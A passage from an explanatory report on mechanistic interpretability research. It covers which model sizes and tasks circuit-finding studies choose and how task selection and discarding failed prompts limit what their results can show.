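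The retraining simultaneously changed the data, the objective and the way the model produces text, so the comparison can't show which change moved the computation. The results locate the strongest effects but don't explain the algorithm in either model, because the 1,000 edges are not complete circuits.

### Which models and tasks do researchers choose?

DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, is the largest open model in the 2025 and 2026 studies covered here, but the researchers did not work out a circuit in it. The studies that tested an algorithm by swapping intermediate results used open models as large as 70 to 72 billion parameters. Anthropic also intervened on Claude Opus 4.5, whose size it has not published. Most circuit searches use much smaller models. The largest in MIB has 8 billion parameters, and Yin and colleagues used models of up to 9 billion.

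Researchers also tend to choose tasks that suit their methods. A suitable task has a short answer, a matched prompt that changes the answer in a known way, and a high success rate. Arad and colleagues explain that MIB includes a model on a task only if it answers at least 75% of the prompts correctly, so GPT-2 small is included only for the name task. The circuit tests for arithmetic also leave out Gemma and Qwen, because those models split numbers into digits.

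These choices are sensible, since a model that can't add has no addition algorithm to find. But they favour tasks where a tidy explanation is most likely. MIB includes two tasks chosen because researchers had hardly studied them, the colour and science questions, and the circuits found for them generally fit less well. Attribution graphs, which don't require a matched prompt, gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried.

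Many studies also discard the prompts that a model gets wrong. MIB's tests of intermediate results mostly do this. Kong and colleagues analysed only prompts that both models in a pair solved, which for Countdown was about 20% of them. Their comparison leaves out every problem that only the retrained model solved, so it can't explain why retraining raised accuracy on this task from 23.6% to 47.7% in the Qwen pair.
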